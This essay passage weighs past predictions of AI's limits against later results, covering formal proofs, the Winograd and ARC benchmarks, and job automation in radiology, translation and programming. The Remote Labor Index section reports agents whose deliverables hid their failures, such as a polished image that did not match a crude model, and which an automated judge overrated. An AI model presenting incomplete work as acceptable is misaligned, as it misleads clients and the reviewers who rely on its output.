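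Marcus and Brundage listed the conversion of written proofs into a form a computer can check among the four tasks that challenge even the most capable people, and it was the first of the four that AI accomplished. Written proofs omit whatever readers can fill in. For example, a textbook might call it obvious that the sum of two even numbers is even. For a computer to check this, somebody has to define an even number as twice a whole number, write the two numbers as 2*a* and 2*b*, and name the rule that turns 2*a* + 2*b* into 2(*a* + *b*). A small program then confirms that each step follows from the ones before. In a research paper, a single "clearly" can replace pages of such steps, so the converter has to understand the argument well enough to rebuild them.

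People found it extremely slow to write proofs that a computer could check. Georges Gonthier's team took six years to finish a checked proof of the odd order theorem, in 2012. That theorem is an early part of the classification of finite simple groups, a proof of about 15,000 pages that sorts the basic building blocks of symmetry. In 2024 the mathematician Kevin Buzzard began a project to check the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, with funding for five years.

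In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of AI agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher, according to the company's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026). The company Axiom Math then announced a computer-checked proof of the whole classification of finite simple groups. Its *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026) reports that dozens of agents, directed by its staff, did the work in 24 days. They found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor, which they could not have done by copying those arguments line by line.

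Converting the proofs of two famous theorems does not show that AI can convert "arbitrary" proofs, and the bet has its own test. After a mathematician objected to the original wording, Marcus and Brundage agreed that AI must convert all of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics that mostly rely on results already in the libraries of checked proofs. Nobody has run that test, but agents that can convert 15,000 pages of group theory should be able to convert 20 ordinary papers, so Marcus's claim for 2029 has almost certainly failed three years early.

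### The critics' replies

Critics have three replies to a record like this. The simplest is that their published examples leaked into the training text, as Bar-Hillel's sentence about the pen probably did. Developers can also fix a famous mistake directly. Both are good reasons to ignore the original questions. LeCun in a way refuted his own example by giving it on a podcast, because there was then a text that explained what happens when you push the table.

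But leaked test problems can't explain most of the improvement. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote over a thousand new school arithmetic problems to match a popular published set. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorised the old ones. The strongest models did about equally well on both sets. Models also couldn't have memorised a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, because none existed.

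Another reply is that the models still have the same weakness, even though they make different mistakes. Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple provided good evidence for this in October 2024 by adding irrelevant remarks to arithmetic problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. The answer is 190, but some models subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. Adding such remarks cut accuracy by up to 65 per cent, much as Jia and Liang's extra sentences had done seven years earlier.

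So the weakness lasted from 2017 to 2024, even though the kind of network changed completely. Newer models soon answered the kiwi question correctly. The failure rate that matters for a forecast is the rate on questions that nobody picked for being hard, and it has fallen a long way. A failure that a critic finds only after a long search is real, but it is little help in predicting whether a user's next question will get a good answer. Inferring a trend from one disappointing release is also risky. In September 2025 Quillette's *ChatGPT-5 and the Limits of Machine Intelligence* treated the reception of GPT-5 as a vindication of Marcus, and about a year later OpenAI's models were solving hundreds of open problems in mathematics.

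Marcus's favourite reply is that progress came from the additions he had called for. In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), he proposed combining neural networks with symbols and explicit knowledge. In Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson*, he points out that AI companies have quietly adopted symbolic methods, for instance in Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, while saying publicly that bigger models would be enough.

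Marcus has a point, because today's models run programs, search databases and use calculators, and the program that checks a formal proof is entirely symbolic. Without that checker, nobody could have trusted agents to write a proof of that length. But symbolic tools don't explain all of the progress. In 2024 Google DeepMind reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with a system that wrote its proofs in a checkable language. A year later Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold with language models that wrote in ordinary English and used no checker. The carrot, trophies and table examples didn't need a symbolic module either. When models do use symbolic tools, a network usually controls when to use them and writes the code for them, whereas Marcus had wanted explicit variables and some innate knowledge built into the system.

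Even if he were right about all of it, the additions wouldn't make his claims with dates correct, because those were about what AI would be able to do by any method. Some of his later predictions are narrower. According to Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications*, a page where people bet on his predictions, he expects that "pure" language models will still make things up and make stupid errors in 2029, while other designs may do better. Hardly anyone will be using a language model without tools by then, so this prediction could come true without affecting anyone's work.

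### Diagnoses that may stand

Several of Marcus's ten limits still apply, although his examples of them no longer do. Networks still need far more text than a child hears. Even their developers can explain only a small part of how a large model reaches an answer. The models still can't be fully trusted. By the end of 2025, the researcher Damien Charlotin had collected several hundred court cases in which someone had filed material fabricated by AI.

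Marcus's central diagnosis, that networks can't go far beyond their training examples, is harder to judge. He had written that with infinite data and computing power there might be little need for any other technique. Training on trillions of words comes closer to that than he expected, and it leaves far fewer everyday questions outside the examples. The models may therefore have got better at the carrot question without overcoming the weakness. If so, he was right about the networks but wrong to assume that their training examples could never cover enough of the world.

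Arithmetic partly supports this view. In 2023 Nouha Dziri and colleagues found that GPT-4, when it had to answer straight away, multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59 per cent of the time and hardly ever succeeded with two four-digit numbers. A person who knows long multiplication can multiply numbers of any length, given enough paper. Models that write out their steps do much better, as people do, and a model with a calculator gets the answer right every time. Research mathematics is hard to fit to this view, because a proof that nobody has found is not among the training examples. A defender of Marcus can answer that the proof's individual steps are among them and that the model only combines them, though mathematicians mostly work that way too.

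## Did tests built to require common sense or general ability require it?

Bar-Hillel based his argument about translation on one sentence about a pen, and Marcus made up his questions a few at a time. Other researchers turned the same idea into large tests with scores. They chose a task that almost anybody can do, and argued that a machine would need common sense, or the ability to learn something new, to do it. If a machine passes such a test and clearly still lacks the ability, the premise that the task requires the ability was false.

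### The trophy and the suitcase

In 2011 Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed testing machines on pronouns. He called the test the Winograd Schema Challenge, after Terry Winograd, who had used a pair of sentences like this in his 1972 thesis:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too small.

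In the first sentence "it" means the trophy, and in the second, the suitcase. Readers get this right without noticing the ambiguity, apparently because they know how things fit into containers.

Levesque designed the pairs so that a program couldn't solve them with simple statistics. The test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random. A program that always picks the nearest noun would answer "suitcase" for either sentence, so on average it would do no better than guessing. The same is true of any clue that doesn't depend on the one word that changes. Levesque also excluded pairs in which that word gives the answer away. For example, if a racecar zooms past a school bus because "it" was going so fast, a program could find the answer just by counting how often "fast" appears near "racecar".

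Douglas Hofstadter, who had been wrong about chess, was right about the Winograd Schema Challenge. In February 2011 he warned Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the test's sentences, that engineers would find "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" for them without making machines understand anything. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) quotes his email and describes what happened next.

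The Winograd test looked very hard at first. At its only contest, in 2016, six programs tried a qualifying round of 60 pronoun problems, mostly from books and newspapers. The best got 58 per cent right, and the others did about as well as chance. Scores on the standard set of 273 Winograd sentences then rose quickly.

| Year | Method | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Written rules plus web searches | 57% |
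| 2018 | Small language models | 64% |
| 2019 | GPT-2 | 71% |
| May 2019 | A language model with extra training on pronouns | 72.5% |
| November 2019 | A larger one, with more of this training | 90% |
| 2020 | GPT-3, with no extra training on pronouns | 88% |
| | People, in most studies | 92 to 96% |

The simplest of these methods uses a language model, which can assign a probability to any piece of text. The program replaces "it" with "the trophy" and then with "the suitcase", and keeps the more probable sentence. Levesque was right that counting pairs of words would fail. But a language model's probabilities depend on the whole sentence, and he had not shown that such statistics would fail too.

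Some of the sentences were also easier than their writers had intended. In one, a tree crashes through a roof, and somebody has to get "it" repaired. People repair roofs, not trees, so word association is enough to work out what "it" refers to. Adam Trichelair and colleagues found 37 such sentences among the 273. In 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues corrected for lenient scoring, leftover clues and extra training, and the models' performance dropped significantly.

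Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI tried to repair the test with WinoGrande, a set of about 44,000 problems written by paid online workers. They trained simple programs to spot giveaway patterns and threw out the problems that these programs usually got right, which left about 12,300. People scored 94 per cent, and the best model at first scored 79 per cent. By 2021 a model had reached 91 per cent.

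The larger set was also sloppier. In one problem, a waiter couldn't cover round tables with square tablecloths because "the ___ were square", but the sentence has already said that the tablecloths are square. Kocijan and colleagues found that 56 per cent of the filtered problems had lost their twin, so the pairing that had made the original test hard to cheat no longer protected them.

### What the proponents concluded

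Kocijan's co-authors included Gary Marcus, as well as Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who had developed the challenge with Levesque. People seem to use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to, and the group concluded that they had been wrong to infer that a machine needed it too. Susskind had made the same objection to economists who studied routine work.

There were good reasons to think that the machines of 2019 and 2020 still lacked common sense. Models that chose the right noun often couldn't pick out the right explanation for the choice. GPT-3 got 88 per cent of the pronouns right, but in the same year it wrote that a person died from drinking grape juice. A machine had done the task without general ability, so the premise that the task required it was false.

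However, machines gained much of that ability soon afterwards. Kocijan and colleagues suggested that a better test might have a machine read a long document and answer questions in its own words, or carry out a new task from spoken or written instructions. Language models now do both routinely. They are much larger than the models that passed the pronoun test, but they learn in basically the same way. Passing that test in 2019 was therefore quite a good sign of what the method would later achieve, even though it was poor evidence that the models already had common sense.

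Levesque had by then come to think that researchers were looking for the wrong thing. Brachman and Levesque (2022), in *Toward a New Science of Common Sense*, define common sense as the ability to use ordinary, everyday knowledge effectively to achieve practical goals. Knowing that a grizzly bear weighs more than a wheelbarrow is only commonsense knowledge, which is what Cyc's staff had spent decades writing down. Common sense is using such knowledge at the right moment, especially when something interrupts a routine. The Waymo that tried to drive round a line of patrol cars lacked common sense, even if a language model could have answered questions about patrol cars. If they are right, no quiz can measure common sense very well, since a machine taking a quiz doesn't have to work out when to use its knowledge.

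### Intelligence as efficient learning

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, wanted to measure how well machines cope with tasks that nobody has prepared them for. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can buy almost any skill with enough training data or enough built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. His definition depends on four things:

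- scope, the range of tasks on which someone is judging the system
- priors, the knowledge and abilities it starts with
- experience, the amount of practice it gets
- generalisation difficulty, how far the new tasks differ from what it has practised

Suppose two people pass the same Portuguese exam, one after 100 hours of study and the other after 400. If the first already spoke Spanish, a fair comparison of their ability to learn has to account for that.

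Chollet's idea of intelligence is close to generality, but it also depends on how much practice a machine needs to learn something. A machine that can learn any game after a million attempts is general in a way, but it isn't very intelligent by Chollet's measure.

He built a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus or ARC, around ideas that nearly all people share, such as objects, symmetry, and inside and outside. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and then apply it to a new grid. Here is an easy made-up one, with the grids described in words:

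| | Starting grid | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | A red block of 6 cells on the left, a blue block of 2 on the right | One red cell |
| Example 2 | A green block of 3 on the left, a yellow block of 8 on the right | One yellow cell |
| Example 3 | Two separate grey blocks of 4, an orange block of 5 | One orange cell |
| Test | Three separate blue blocks of 3, a green block of 4 | ? |

After the first example, the rule could be to take the colour on the left. The second example rules that out, but the rule could still be to take the colour that fills the most cells. The third rules that out too, because grey fills eight cells and orange only five. The remaining rule is to take the colour of the biggest single block, so the answer is one green cell. Finding this rule requires thinking of touching cells as one object, which people do automatically and a program has to learn or have built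 in.

### Three versions of ARC

| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 2019 | March 2025 | March 2026 |
| Task | Grid puzzles, about 30 seconds each for a person | Harder grid puzzles, about 5 minutes each | Small video games without instructions |
| People | Average about 64% in one large study | Average 60% | At least two of ten testers finished each game |
| Early machine score | About 20% (2020) | 3% (April 2025) | Under 1% (March 2026) |
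| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 98.5% | 95.8% | 70.3% on the standard setup, 100% on an adapted one |

People do less well on these puzzles than is often assumed. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports that he puts human performance on the first version above 95 per cent. But when Solim LeGris and colleagues at New York University gave the puzzles to more than 1,700 people online, the average on the harder public set was about 64 per cent. The claim that people can solve 100 per cent of the third version means that at least one person solved each game, not that a typical person would solve them all.

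The first version of ARC went unsolved for five years. The winner of a 2020 contest scored about 20 per cent with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations until one fitted the examples. Making language models bigger helped little, and even GPT-4.5 scored only about 10 per cent. In June 2024 Chollet told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that OpenAI had set back progress towards general AI by five to ten years (quoted in Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*). He thought the company's success had drawn everybody into language models and away from other ideas. He also doubted that a language model would reach 80 per cent on ARC within a year.

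Chollet had just co-founded ARC Prize to pay for new ideas, and ARC Prize (2024) reported that its first contest raised the best score from 33 to 55.5 per cent. Many of the best entries used test-time training, in which a program adjusts its neural network using a puzzle's examples before answering. In December 2024, six months after his remark, OpenAI's o3, a language model trained to write out its reasoning, scored 75.7 per cent, and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computing.

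Chollet accepted the result and wrote that everybody would have to update their intuitions about AI. He also correctly predicted that o3 would score under 30 per cent on the next version. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* reported the score the following April.

How well Chollet's 2024 view has aged depends on its scope. If he meant models that only continue text, he was largely right. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that the newest such models still did badly on the first version of his test, and in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) maintained that this kind of training had stopped improving true generalisation. But he was talking about a whole line of research, and that research produced the models that beat his test. At least by that measure, OpenAI had not set the field back by five years.

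ARC Prize reported in December 2025 that the best commercial model scored 37.6 per cent on the second version, at $2.20 a puzzle, while that year's contest winner scored 24 per cent at 20 cents a puzzle. By July 2026 a model had reached 92.5 per cent. Before that, people had found the low scores reassuring. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, correctly points out that a chart of the GPT models' scores on the second version would mostly be a flat line, but this was a bad basis for a forecast about 2030.

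### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and has a few possible actions, but isn't told the controls, the rules or even the aim. To win, the player has to try actions, work out what they do and guess what counts as winning. Each later level adds something new.

The score depends on how many actions a machine takes compared with a human baseline, roughly the median among the testers who finished the level. If the baseline is *h* actions and the machine takes *a*, it gets

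(*h* ÷ *a*)²

for that level, with a limit on how much credit it can earn for beating people. If people need 10 actions and the machine needs 20, it gets 25 per cent. Later levels also count for more, and in a game with five levels the first is worth only a fifteenth of the total. A machine that finished just the first level of every such game, with twice as many actions as people, would score 1.7 per cent. The best model in March 2026 scored 0.5 per cent, so the models were failing almost completely.

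In the same month, the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) said results like these suggested "fundamental gaps in adaptive exploration capabilities". By July a model had reached 7.78 per cent. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the standard setup and 99.9 per cent on an adapted one, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The November figures in the table, for its successor GPT-6.2 Astra, are ARC Prize's, as reported in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

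The setups differ mostly in memory. In the standard one, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes down. The adapted one also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. ARC Prize thinks a truly general machine should manage without this help. That seems a little strict, because the people in its tests remembered their own thoughts between moves.

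Memory may also explain part of the earlier failure. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues wrapped existing models in software that made them write each game's rules as a program, test it against what happened and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13 to 95 per cent with no change to its network. The public games are easier, and anyone can study them in advance, so this result overstates the gain. Still, anyone who took the July score as a measure of what the model lacked would have badly underestimated what it could do a few weeks later with better software.

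The foundation's own forecast also failed. Before the launch, it expected that machines would still need more actions than people even after they learned to win. With the adapted setup, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. Astra was much more expensive, costing about $26,000 for the 55 games on the standard setup, or roughly $475 each, while the human testers received about $13 for each game they attempted. But Chollet's definition compares how much experience learners need, and Astra did better than people on that measure.

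### Gained, unneeded or trained for

A machine may pass a test because it has gained the ability in question, because the test never required that ability, or because its developers trained it for that kind of test. These explanations can overlap, but each leads to different expectations.

| Explanation | What else one would expect |
|---|---|
| The machine gained the ability | It also does well on unfamiliar tasks that need the same ability but look quite different |
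| The test didn't need the ability | A narrow program built only for the test passes too |
| Developers trained towards the test | Scores fall when somebody changes the surface details or uses puzzles of a new type |

Narrow programs did well on both versions of the ARC-AGI puzzles. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small network that Vakde trained from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger solved 13 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles without a neural network, for a tiny fraction of a cent each. These scores are far from a pass, but *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won this year's contest on ARC-AGI-2 with 91.25 per cent, well above the average person's score, using a system that runs offline. A program built for a puzzle contest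 is not general enough to threaten a translator's or a clerk's job, so the puzzles did not require that much generality.

There is also good evidence that training helped. ARC's files store each colour as a digit. The foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 without mentioning ARC or explaining the digits, but the model wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning, which is the correct code. It must have learned this from ARC material. The foundation believes that developers have also trained models on huge numbers of similar puzzles, whether or not they meant to target the test. OpenAI had trained the o3 of December 2024 on part of the public set. The o3 it released four months later had no such training and scored only 53 per cent on the first version of ARC, though it was also a smaller model.

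In 2025 Claas Beger, Melanie Mitchell and colleagues checked for shortcuts by asking models to state the rules they used on a simpler set of ARC-style puzzles. The best models gave about as many right answers as people, but more often than people they relied on a surface feature of the digits that happened to work. In the made-up puzzle above, a model could get the right answer by choosing the colour that fills the longest row, but it would fail if the puzzle had a long, thin block next to a bigger square one.

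The games are better evidence that models gained something. The foundation deliberately made the private games unlike the public ones, so practising on the public ones helps less. The games also show differences between models that score alike on the puzzles. On ARC Prize's list of results, Inkling 2 Small and Claude Sonnet 5.5 both scored a little over 80 per cent on the second version of the puzzles, but Inkling scored 2.55 per cent on the games and Sonnet scored 72.44. Different setups may explain some of that gap. Astra's notes recorded the objects, the rules and its unfinished plans in a shorthand it had made up for each game, much as Chollet had hoped.

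Even so, the games don't strictly require a general machine. Tufa Labs won a trial contest in 2025 with a small network that learned which actions would change the picture, and it scored 12.58 per cent on three hidden games. Tufa Labs also won the 2026 contest, with an entry built for it that scored 72.56 per cent. The contest uses a different set of private games, so this score isn't directly comparable with Astra's 70.3 per cent.

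The strongest evidence that models became more general therefore comes from outside the tests. Unlike the narrow contest programs, the type of model that plays the games also writes software and legal briefs, and it has solved open problems in mathematics, which had no solutions to train on.

ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation but doesn't claim that Astra is a general intelligence. It had said at the launch that even a perfect score wouldn't prove general intelligence. Its games are small and closed, with fixed rules and a definite way to win. It plans a fourth version for early 2027, which will test whether machines can come up with new ideas. In December 2024 Chollet proposed a different standard, that general AI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for machines. If ordinary people also do badly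 on the fourth version, the test will no longer measure that gap between people and machines.

Tasks that meet Chollet's description still exist. In October 2026, Elorian and Scale AI released 522 questions about pictures and videos, such as whether a bookcase has room for more books. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 476*, reports that people got 93.1 per cent right and GPT-6 Astra, the best model, got 53.6 per cent. The most common mistakes were missing a detail that decided the answer and misidentifying a person or object. So at least part of the problem is that the model doesn't see well enough, and we can't tell from the score alone how much common sense it would show if it saw better.

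## Did lack of generality protect whole jobs after machines could do the tasks?

Tests like ARC measure how well a machine does a task, not whether a worker will keep her job. She may keep it long after machines can do most of her tasks, as telephone operators did. One reason is that machines can get unusual cases wrong. If a program settles 98 of 100 insurance claims correctly, somebody still has to find the other two. Somebody also has to answer for the result, which can mean signing it and being liable for it. Most work also involves other people, who must agree on what they want and often change their minds halfway through. And a job can't go much faster than its slowest remaining step.

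That last reason matters more than most people expect. Suppose a surveyor needs ten hours to value a house: one hour at the house and nine hours comparing sales, calculating and writing the report. New software makes the nine hours of desk work ten times faster, so it takes 54 minutes. A valuation now takes 1 hour and 54 minutes, and in a 38-hour week she finishes 20 of them instead of 3.8. Software has made 90 per cent of her work ten times faster, but her output has risen only 5.3 times. In general, if machines make a share *p* of the work *s* times faster, output rises by a factor of

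1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*)

Even if the software did its part instantly, the surveyor's output would rise only tenfold, because she would still need an hour at each house. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

Some surveyors will still be needed for the hour at the house, but that hour doesn't determine how many. Nineteen surveyors can now produce the 380 valuations a week that used to take a hundred. As with Reuther's engine blocks, all hundred will keep their jobs only if demand for valuations grows as much as each surveyor's output has.

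### Radiology

The most famous forecast about a whole job came from Geoffrey Hinton, who said at a conference in Toronto in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. According to The New Republic, he argued that it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. He also compared radiologists to a cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and hasn't looked down (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*).

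The economist Joshua Gans, who was there when Hinton spoke, separates Hinton's prediction about deep learning from his advice to stop training radiologists. The advice follows from the prediction only if reading images is nearly all of a radiologist's job. In 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had been talking only about image analysis.

Machines did become good at some of radiologists' work. In 2017 Pranav Rajpurkar and colleagues at Stanford trained a network on more than 100,000 chest X-rays, and it detected pneumonia slightly better than the average of four radiologists. The next year John Zech and colleagues tested a similar network on X-rays from hospitals it hadn't been trained on. In three of five comparisons, it did worse than on X-rays from the hospitals it had been trained on. The network could identify almost perfectly which hospital an image came from, and pneumonia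 was far more common at one hospital than at another, so recognising the hospital helped it predict pneumonia in the training data but not elsewhere.

By 2023 software was saving radiologists a lot of reading in at least one kind of screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. Kristina Lång and colleagues had software score about 40,000 women's mammograms for risk, and a second radiologist read only those with the highest scores. Radiologists found 244 cancers in this group, compared with 203 in a similar group screened the usual way, and did 44 per cent fewer readings.

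General models were still weak on hard cases in 2025. When Suvrankar Datta and colleagues tested radiologists and GPT-5 on 50 difficult scans, the radiologists diagnosed 83 per cent correctly and GPT-5 diagnosed 30 per cent. A Google model reached 51 per cent that November. Knowable Magazine nevertheless describes image-reading AI as matching or exceeding physicians. Hinton's prediction about reading images had not come true by 2021, but by 2026 it arguably had for some common types of scan.

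Hinton's advice was much worse. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the number of active radiologists in the United States grew by about 10 per cent over those ten years. Their average pay rose 9 per cent in a year to reach $571,000 in 2025, and in May 2026 one recruiting firm counted 7,469 open radiology jobs. A doctor who ignored Hinton and started a five-year residency in 2016 finished in time to benefit from a severe shortage. Hinton may have contributed slightly to that shortage, since a young doctor writing in the New Republic knows a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions.

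Several different things protected radiologists, and each could end in its own way.

| Protection | How it worked for radiologists | What could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing generality | Software missed unusual cases, and couldn't advise other doctors or carry out procedures | More capable machines |
| Law | Medicare and Medicaid, the big US public health programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final read. Nobody is sure who would be liable for a machine's missed diagnosis | A change in the rules |
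| Demand | Caseloads rose 25% between 2018 and early 2025, as the population aged and AI tools made scans quicker and cheaper | Output per radiologist growing faster than the number of scans |
| Habit | Hospitals organised the work around a doctor reading each scan | Competitors who reorganise it |

Dhanoa and colleagues timed radiologists at three Vancouver hospitals and reported in 2013 that they spent about 36 per cent of their time interpreting images. By a rough calculation, if perfect software had taken over all of that work, the other 64 per cent would have remained, and each radiologist could have handled about 1.56 times as many cases. With 25 per cent more cases, hospitals would have needed about 80 per cent as many radiologists. So even perfect image reading would probably have eliminated only about a fifth of the jobs, far fewer than Hinton implied. The software's mistakes and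 Medicare's rule protected that fifth, but their effects can't be separated with the available figures.

Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, explains in Smithsonian Magazine that even if the software is better than people on average, it will still make some errors that people would not. A radiologist then has to check a long run of correct decisions to find the rare wrong one. The software's lack of generality therefore keeps some work for radiologists, but the work is tedious and could easily take fewer people.

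*AI Didn't Replace the Radiologist. It Replaced the Junior One* (Gong, Li and Liu, 2026) describes how iKang, which runs more than 150 health-check centres in China and interprets 7 to 8 million images a year, gave the first reading to AI and reduced its number of radiologists. Over the past decade, the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group that treats many complicated patients, increased its radiology staff by 55 per cent. American payment rules don't apply to iKang, and a health-check centre sees mostly routine images. iKang therefore faced fewer legal barriers and also had less need for generality, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered more.

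### Translators

Translation jobs seem to have much less legal protection. Courts and immigration offices often want a person to certify a translated document, but anybody may use a machine to translate a hotel's website.

For a long time translators did well anyway, and their numbers in the United States grew quickly, but that growth then stopped. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 76,000 interpreters and translators in 2018 and 75,000 in 2024. Median pay rose by about 19 per cent over those six years, to roughly $59,000, while prices rose by about 25 per cent. These figures probably understate the change for translators, because they include interpreters, who work face to face in hospitals and courts, and because the pay figures exclude the self-employed.

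Carl Benedikt Frey, co-author of the 47 per cent estimate, and Pedro Llanos-Paredes found in 2025 that translators' employment grew more slowly in parts of the country where people used Google Translate more. They estimated that without machine translation there would have been about 28,000 more translating jobs by 2023. In an early 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British trade union, 36 per cent of the translators who replied said they had already lost work to generative AI, and 43 per cent said it had lowered their income. Translators with a grievance may have been more likely to reply.

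Freelancers later lost more work. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) cites a count of more than 2.2 million job postings on Upwork, a large freelance marketplace, in which translation jobs fell by 20 per cent in 2025 and writing jobs by 32 per cent. Many of the lost jobs were small ones, such as translating an ordinary document, that clients could now do themselves with a chatbot.

Cheaper translation increased demand, just as cheaper scans did. In 2016 Google said its service translated more than 100 billion words a day. It would take 40 million human translators, each translating 2,500 words a day, to do that much. But machines did nearly all of this extra work, so it created hardly any jobs. More scans meant more work for radiologists because a radiologist still had to deal with each one.

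Skill also became less of an advantage on Upwork. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes how Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA followed 49,610 freelancers there from 2021 to early 2026. In the categories most exposed to language models, demand fell by about 7 per cent. Clients still hired people, but a freelancer's education, job history and ratings became about 8 per cent less useful for predicting who got hired, and the hourly rate became more useful.

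### Whole projects

Counting jobs doesn't separate these kinds of protection. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tried to measure directly how much paid work machines could do from start to finish. They collected 240 projects, mostly by paying freelancers on Upwork for copies of work they had already done. Each project includes the client's brief, the files needed for the job and the professional's finished work. The projects include architectural plans, animated advertisements and data analysis, and half took the professional more than 11.5 hours.

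An AI agent, a model that can use software and work through many steps on its own, gets the same brief and files. Three people then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The law, the client's habits and the demand for such work don't affect the score, so a low score means the machine couldn't do the job.

In the first scores, from October 2025, the best agent, Manus, produced acceptable work for six projects, or 2.5 per cent. It would have earned $1,720 out of a possible $143,991. Nearly half the rejected work was of poor quality, and more than a third was incomplete. One agent delivered an 8-second video when the client wanted 8 minutes. Agents did better at sound effects, logos, reports, and charts that need only code.

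In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a score of 15.8 per cent, or about 38 projects, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Some of the increase came from giving the agents a desktop computer with over 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours for each project, and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the money ran out. These scores predate GPT-6 Astra and the other leading models of late 2026.

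Some agents' work also hid what they couldn't do. When asked for a floor plan and pictures of a redesigned bathroom, GPT-5.5 delivered a crude 3D model and an attractive picture from an image generator that didn't match it. An automated judge tried by the Center for AI Safety passed nearly three times as much of GPT-5.5's work as the human judges did. An employer who replaced both the worker and the person checking the work with AI would have missed many failures.

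The July result suggests that most of this work was still safe because machines lacked some ability, though sometimes a narrow one. Many failures occurred because the agents couldn't inspect a drawing, operate a graphics program or notice that a game looked wrong. Projects that took people longer were no harder for the agents, which could write a lot of code in minutes and still fail to transcribe a short piece of music.

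The index also leaves out projects that require talking to the client or working in a team. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the index's projects are well defined and largely self-contained, so even a high score wouldn't mean that machines could do whole professions. For example, no project tests whether a machine can find out what a client means by "make it friendlier", as a freelance designer has to.

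### Programmers

Machines have greatly sped up one stage of software development, writing code. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang studied more than 100,000 developers who share code on the website GitHub, and Eastwood reports their 2026 results in *AI boosts worker productivity*. Tools that suggest code as the programmer types raised coding activity by 40 per cent. Adding agents that write code alongside the programmer brought the increase to 140 per cent, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180 per cent.

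Far less of this reached users. Developers with AI started 50 per cent more projects and released 30 per cent more software. New apps multiplied in the app stores from early 2025, but downloads and reviews didn't rise to match, so many of the new apps probably had almost no users.

Amdahl's law roughly fits these figures. The agents that work alone can't release software, so the 30 per cent rise in releases is best compared with the 140 per cent rise in coding. If coding became 2.4 times as fast but releases rose by only 30 per cent, the law implies that coding made up about 40 per cent of the work needed for a release. People did much of the rest, such as reviewing changes, testing and deciding what users might want.

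Reviewing code takes some generality, because the reviewer has to imagine how a change could go wrong in a system that nobody fully understands. Demand limits downloads, though. Better agents may get more apps released, but they can't give people more time to use them.

### Young workers

If machines do the routine part of a job and people do the rest, firms should still want experienced workers but need fewer beginners. The best evidence for this comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from the payroll company ADP covering between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month at American firms.

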